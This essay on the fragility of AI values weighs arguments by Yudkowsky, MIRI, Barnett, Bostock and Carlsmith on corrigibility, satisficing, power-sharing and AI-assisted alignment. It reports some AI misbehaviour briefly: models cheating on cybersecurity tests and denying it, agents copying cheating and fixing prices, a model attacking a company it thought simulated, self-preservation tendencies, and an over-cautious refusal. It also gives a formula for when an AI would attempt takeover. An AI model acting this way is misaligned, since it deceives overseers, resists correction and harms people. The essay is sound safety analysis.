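Someone outside the model ran each of these searches, so euphorics show that a model's ratings are unreliable far from ordinary cases, but not that the model would steer the world towards such cases. Similarly, a company could design a slot machine that a kind and sensible woman finds hard to leave. This would reveal a weakness in her, but it wouldn't show that she would spend her life building slot machines if she had the money.

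The test with four options comes a little closer, since the models returned to the images on their own, but the researchers had made the images and made them available. When the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, models complied somewhat more often, usually by less than 5 percentage points and rarely by more than 10. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman found that models do not write better for a preferred outcome. In Gioino (2026), *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo says it is unclear whether a model's apparent feelings are its own or belong to a character it is playing. If they belong to a character, a different character might not want the images.

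The Center for AI Safety warns that blindly maximizing the preferences of AI systems is unlikely to produce outcomes that people want. The experiments support this warning even if no model would maximize its own preferences, because when developers use one model to judge another during training, the training reinforces outputs that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

### An experiment that comes closer

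A better test would have the model do the searching. Researchers could ask it to plan a year of life in a care home with a very large imaginary budget. It would write and revise many plans, rate them, and submit the one it rated highest after considering 10, 1,000 or 100,000. People who had not seen the ratings, including care home residents, would then compare the submitted plans. If the model's values were precise enough, people should like the plans from longer searches at least as much as those from shorter ones. If small errors in its values led to large losses, approval would rise and then fall as the searches got longer, and the plans might become alike, repeating the same afternoon every day.

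The model should be free to stop early or reject its top-rated plan, because a careful agent might distrust a rating that looks too good. When people disliked a plan the model chose, the researchers could tell the model its consequences plainly and ask it to choose again. If it switched to the plan people preferred, it had probably misjudged the facts, but if it kept its choice, its values would more likely explain the disagreement.

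Researchers could also run the test on the two models that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained, which differ only in whether 5% of their training rewarded good traits. If broad goodness makes a model's values more precise, people's approval should last through a longer search with the model trained on good traits than with the other. If approval fell at the same point for both, the training would have made the model nicer without making its values noticeably more precise.

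## Whether roughly good values could be enough

Yudkowsky called the insecure-code result possibly the best AI news of the year. He thought the clustering of good traits would make weaker AI systems safer to use for a while, but he did not withdraw any part of his argument about superintelligence. Some people who largely accept the fragility of value are more hopeful. They think roughly good values could be enough, provided nobody gives a system with such values unchecked power to reshape the world.

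### Yudkowsky's reading

In the February 2025 posts that Mowshowitz collected, Yudkowsky took the result to mean that language models contain a "central good-evil discriminator" in which many good things are tangled together, including some that depend on skill, such as secure code. This would explain why training on insecure code had such broad effects. If the parts of an AI's alignment are tightly connected, rather than so loosely that changing one hardly affects the rest, developers can change the parts they cannot see by training its visible behaviour.

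He concluded that people might get more use out of AI before it turned on them, for example in biotechnology and perhaps in making humans more intelligent. But he also thought that if developers trained an AI not to improve itself and other pressures overcame that training, the AI might turn bad more broadly.

Yudkowsky did not think any of this changed the final outcome. He compared current models to someone who has memorized a million routes through a town, and a superintelligence to someone with a map. He expected a superintelligence to keep its knowledge, planning and preferences separate, so that learning to write bad code would no longer give it a bad character. He noted that the insecure-code models had presumably not forgotten how to speak English, so their basic abilities could not be closely tied to their alignment.

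Mowshowitz expects the effect to grow and then shrink as models improve. Better models should at first infer more readily that they are supposed to be bad, and later be precise enough to learn that only the code is supposed to be bad. GPT-4.1 became misaligned more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo. This fits the first half of the prediction, but three models from one company are not enough to show where the effect peaks.

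Later experiments suggest that good traits are only loosely linked even in current models. Scores on OpenAI's alignment tests correlate only weakly, and Hunter and colleagues found that warmth and honesty vary separately. These results weaken Yudkowsky's good news, but his bad news is also incomplete. A superintelligence that could tell bad code from bad character would lose one safeguard, but that ability alone would not give it bad values.

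### MIRI's two objections

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, calls the clustering result positive but minor. It argues that the "goodness" direction inside a model is probably not actual goodness, and that the result would probably not be good if a superintelligence steered the world as hard as it could in that direction. As evidence that models handle obvious trade-offs badly, the supplement cites Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

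That is weak evidence about a model's concept of goodness, since an old model's refusals may reflect clumsy safety training. The euphoric images are better evidence that a model's ratings can go badly wrong when a search tries hard to maximize them, although nobody has optimized the world for a "goodness" direction.

The other objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A little training is enough to make a model express good values, or to switch it to expressing bad ones. ChatGPT can write that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage them. On this view, a good persona is superficial, and the mechanism that selects the persona is what matters.

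A developer would have to answer both objections to build a safe superintelligence that acts on its own values. Even a perfect concept of goodness doesn't help if the machine pursues something else, and if the machine does fully pursue its concept of goodness, flaws in that concept may still ruin the future.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* partly answers the objection about drives. Evolution could not give early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean before developers train them to behave well, so those concepts are available to shape their motives. Carlsmith also thinks that anyone who takes the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign that alignment is hard should take good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier.

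### Barnett and the genie

An argument in 2023 was also about knowing and caring. Yudkowsky had written a parable in which someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie gets her out in a way that kills her. Soares had used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. In both stories, the instructions leave out most of what the person wants.

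Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic. He says developers need both a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and an AI that cares about what the function rates highly. He thinks MIRI had expected both to be hard to get. In his view, GPT-4 came close to providing the function, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good, but he does not claim that it cared about the answer.

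Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He said the hard part was getting values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Both sides could find support in MIRI's older writing. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which supports Barnett's reading. Soares pointed to another line of his, where he wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

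They disagreed less about fragility itself. Barnett's standard for the function was an ordinary person's judgment. Soares answered that ordinary people cannot directly name anything that a superintelligence could safely maximize, though careful people might do it indirectly, for instance by pointing the machine at whatever humanity would want after long reflection. Barnett accepted that a human-level function might fail under extreme optimization, but he thought millions of human-level AIs with good values would help people deal with that.

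Experiments that use language models as judges support both men. A function of the kind Barnett described works for ordinary purposes but fails when training exploits its weaknesses. A year later, Barnett restated his argument in terms of behaviour, observing that language models usually do what users mean, whereas the genie and the broom follow instructions to disastrous extremes. This argument is better because it concerns models' behaviour as well as their knowledge.

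### Would a good character survive becoming superintelligent?

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (2026) assumes that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that good personas would still not make superintelligence safe. Bostock compares a language model to a market where traders bet on the next piece of text. Pre-training enriches the traders who predict human writing well. Character training then needs only a few examples because it only moves money between traders who are already rich, such as from those who bet on a grumpy assistant to those who bet on a cheerful one.

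Language models have not learned to predict a real superintelligence, because their training text contains nothing written by one. Developers would have to create that ability through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and the model's good character would have to extend to situations that no human has faced. Suppose a robot is making coffee and a baby is in its way. A friendly character will not think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea. But a superintelligence will also make choices that involve concepts people do not have. Bostock uses nonsense words for these concepts and asks whether a virtuous character would rather "plork" humanity's "greenge" or "warth" it.

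People who became far more intelligent would also have to extend their values, but they would do it by gradually fitting their picture of the world and their wishes for it to each other. A model that behaves like a person may not learn like one. Nobody would choose to grow up by solving endless mathematics and programming problems for rewards and punishments. Bostock therefore expects a grown-up Claude to have different values from grown-up humans, and considers the difference fatal because value is fragile.

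One commenter pointed out that enhanced humans would have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate either. Selecting embryos might be fairly safe but could enhance people only to a limited degree, while altering brains directly might cause the same problems as reinforcement learning. Including these limits and risks makes the comparison between enhanced humans and the model fairer but doesn't make the model any safer.

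Another commenter expected the motives that training strengthens to persist, because a model would not suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and start guessing how a superintelligence behaves. On this view, the danger would be a character that had only pretended to be virtuous and stopped once it had enough power. Others mentioned the benevolent machines in Iain Banks's novels. Bostock replied that such texts show how a human imagines a superintelligence, so they give the model no superintelligent character to select.

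The fragility of value is a premise of Bostock's argument, so the argument cannot also support it. The argument does give a reason to expect a superintelligence to have imprecise values. Whether that imprecision would be fatal depends on the kind of error. In the budget example, weights that are wrong by a fifth do little damage. The reply about persistence is also incomplete, since traits can change a little at each step and end up far from where they began.

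Researchers could measure this drift by saving copies of a model during a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then testing how each copy weighs safety against independence. Drift is a concern because reinforcement learning on coding roughly halved the score for compassion towards animals in Seawell and colleagues' model, although that value may have been unusually easy to lose.

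### Accepting correction

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them extremely hard. He also doubts that current methods can get such goals exactly right. But he thinks developers should not try to build that kind of AI, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign because people would trust it to run the future without correction. Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely and do not resist being shut down or changed.

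Such an AI needs to care about what it is doing as well as what will result. Someone with a strict rule against lying will not lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. Similarly, an AI that judged its present action only by whether it followed instructions would let people switch it off. An AI that aimed to maximize its total obedience over time might resist, so that it could obey more instructions later.

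If an AI is willing to accept correction, its other values can be less precise. It might care slightly too much about an old man's safety, for example, but his daughters could overrule it. That willingness has to hold, though, in every situation where the AI has a real chance to escape control. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image classifiers, which are useful even though specially designed pictures can fool them. The comparison is less reassuring if the AI itself is looking for exceptions.

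An AI that pursues a goal but is not allowed to lie will look for a harmful way to reach it without lying, a problem researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. The Claude Mythos 5 incident was similar in that the model did not have to decide that attacking a real company was acceptable, because it could go on believing that the company was simulated. If an ordinary exercise can put that much pressure on how a model reads the evidence, a goal it had cared about for years might put even more.

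The evidence on whether training produces corrigibility is mixed. OpenAI's researchers increased corrigibility by rewarding it directly, but it remained one of the weakest traits they tested, and the models that Hunter and colleagues trained on duty-based ethics became more inclined to preserve themselves. Good values in general may even make a model less corrigible. A kind and principled woman would probably refuse to let her employer rewrite her values, and a model that learned its character from people like her might refuse too. But Carlsmith observes that people resist death and brainwashing without trying to kill everyone else, so a model doesn't have to be perfectly corrigible to be fairly safe.

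### Stopping at good enough

An AI could also avoid extreme outcomes by not searching for them. In the earlier example of a million plans with heavy-tailed errors, the plan with the highest score was hardly better than a random one. An agent that instead picked at random from the top-scoring tenth would get a plan about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. Both methods use the same scores, but few of the plans in the top tenth are there because of an enormous error.

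This works only if the values are roughly right. An AI that cares only about making paperclips still makes nothing that people want, even if it puts limited effort into it. The clustering of good traits is especially useful because it makes it more likely that the plans a model rates as fairly good are fairly good.

The AI would also need to be satisfied with a limited amount of what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one that has no limit, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that an AI that wants more will try to take over the world only if that desire outweighs its reasons not to. An AI that got 99% of what it wanted from a small share of the world's resources might not risk much for the last 1%. He also notes that companies may want AIs that plan years ahead, but have little commercial reason to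 build one that cares about the whole future of the universe.

Some evidence suggests that models have values of this kind. In Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices, the value models placed on saving lives rose roughly with the logarithm of the number saved, so each additional life added less. But models do not always stop when they should. Developers commonly train them by rewarding whatever scores highest, which is how the GPT model came to write about weddings. Mythos 5 also kept trying to complete an exercise that it could not complete by permitted means.

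Even a moderate AI can be used in an extreme search. A company could ask it for a million plans, have it rate them all and carry out the one with the highest rating. Each answer might be sensible, yet the company would be selecting for the AI's largest mistake. The system's users would need to show restraint too.

### Sharing power

Dividing control of the future among several AIs would keep any one AI's errors from deciding it, but Carlsmith has looked for a strong argument that this solves the problem and has not found one. If one AI wants only paperclips, another only staples and a third only thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them still produces little that humans value. AIs with different values might also strike a bargain and then act as one agent.

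The budget example suggests when sharing power among agents would help. One agent with linear values provides only its favourite good. Ten such agents, each with a tenth of the budget and a different favourite, would provide all ten goods in the right amounts. Small errors in their weights would also tend to cancel out if the errors were independent. So each agent's values can be imprecise, as long as the agents value things people value and do not all make the same mistake. Many copies of one model would make the same mistakes. The larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study had increasingly similar preferences, which suggests that different models may also share mistakes, though euphoric images made for one model had little effect on others.

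In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that even AIs with quite different values from ours would seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with humans instead of overthrowing their institutions. Trade can make both sides richer. If the economy grew a hundredfold and humans kept a tenth of it, they would have ten times as much as before. This outcome requires AIs to keep agreements and respect property, which is less demanding than sharing all human values.

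But an AI has to prefer this arrangement to seizing power. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and a peaceful life alongside people at B, and that it dislikes the act of seizing power by an amount c. It will try only if its chance of success p satisfies

p > (B + c)/100.

An AI that likes the peaceful world nearly as much as its own rule, with B = 90, will try to seize power only if its chance of success is above 90%, assuming it has no dislike of seizing power (c = 0). If c is 15, it will never try. An AI with B = 10 and c = 15 will try once its chance exceeds 25%. Carlsmith points out that the fragility of value can make B low, because an AI with slightly different values might find a human future as worthless as people would find the AI's. He suggests that people could raise B by credibly promising AIs a share of the future. But if success is nearly certain,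 even an AI with B = 99 has a reason to try if it has no dislike of seizing power.

Experiments give little evidence that AIs have the habits needed to share power. Most of Vaid's agents began to cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it, and another Claude model fixed prices in a business simulation. Agents that copy each other's misconduct do not check each other well. People's share of power could also shrink over time. If AIs did nearly all the work, people would have only their property to live on and would depend on AIs continuing to respect it.

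### Good enough to help with the next system

Several people in these disputes hope to rely on AIs that are capable enough to do research but not to take over. Carlsmith thinks that if such AIs followed instructions about as reliably as current models do, people could get a great deal of useful work from them, including work on making later AIs safe. A commenter on Bostock's post argued that the training text contains no superintelligence but plenty of human scientists, so developers could aim for a trustworthy researcher of roughly human ability. Bostock's objection has much less force against that aim.

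These researchers would need to be honest about their results, careful with evidence and willing to report that a method had failed, but they would not need exact human values. Precision matters most when they judge the next system, because errors there can accumulate. Suppose the first system's weights are wrong by 20% and each generation makes the next one's errors a fifth smaller than its own. After ten generations the errors are about 2%, which is practically harmless in the budget example. If the errors instead grow by a tenth each generation, they reach 52%, which does as much damage as wasting about 15% of the budget. How well each generation corrects the next therefore matters more than a modest difference in how good the first system is.

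Current models are not yet honest enough for this plan, since most of those that cheated in the UK's cybersecurity tests would not admit it. Small flaws can also pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it, as ChatGPT's fondness for goblins probably did. A slight tendency to judge safety research too generously would be much harder to notice than a fondness for goblins, especially if the same model had helped write the tests.

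A good AI researcher might also conclude that people should stop trying to build superintelligence. Some commenters hoped that capable models would say so if nobody had a safe plan. Bostock expects a company to retrain any model that refused to work, and thinks the strongest drive in future Claude models will be to write code for Anthropic. Yudkowsky had a similar reservation about his own good news, and thought only "a different Earth" would avoid throwing the advantage away in an arms race. A roughly good system can help people only if they leave enough time to check its work and are willing to delay the next system when it finds a problem.
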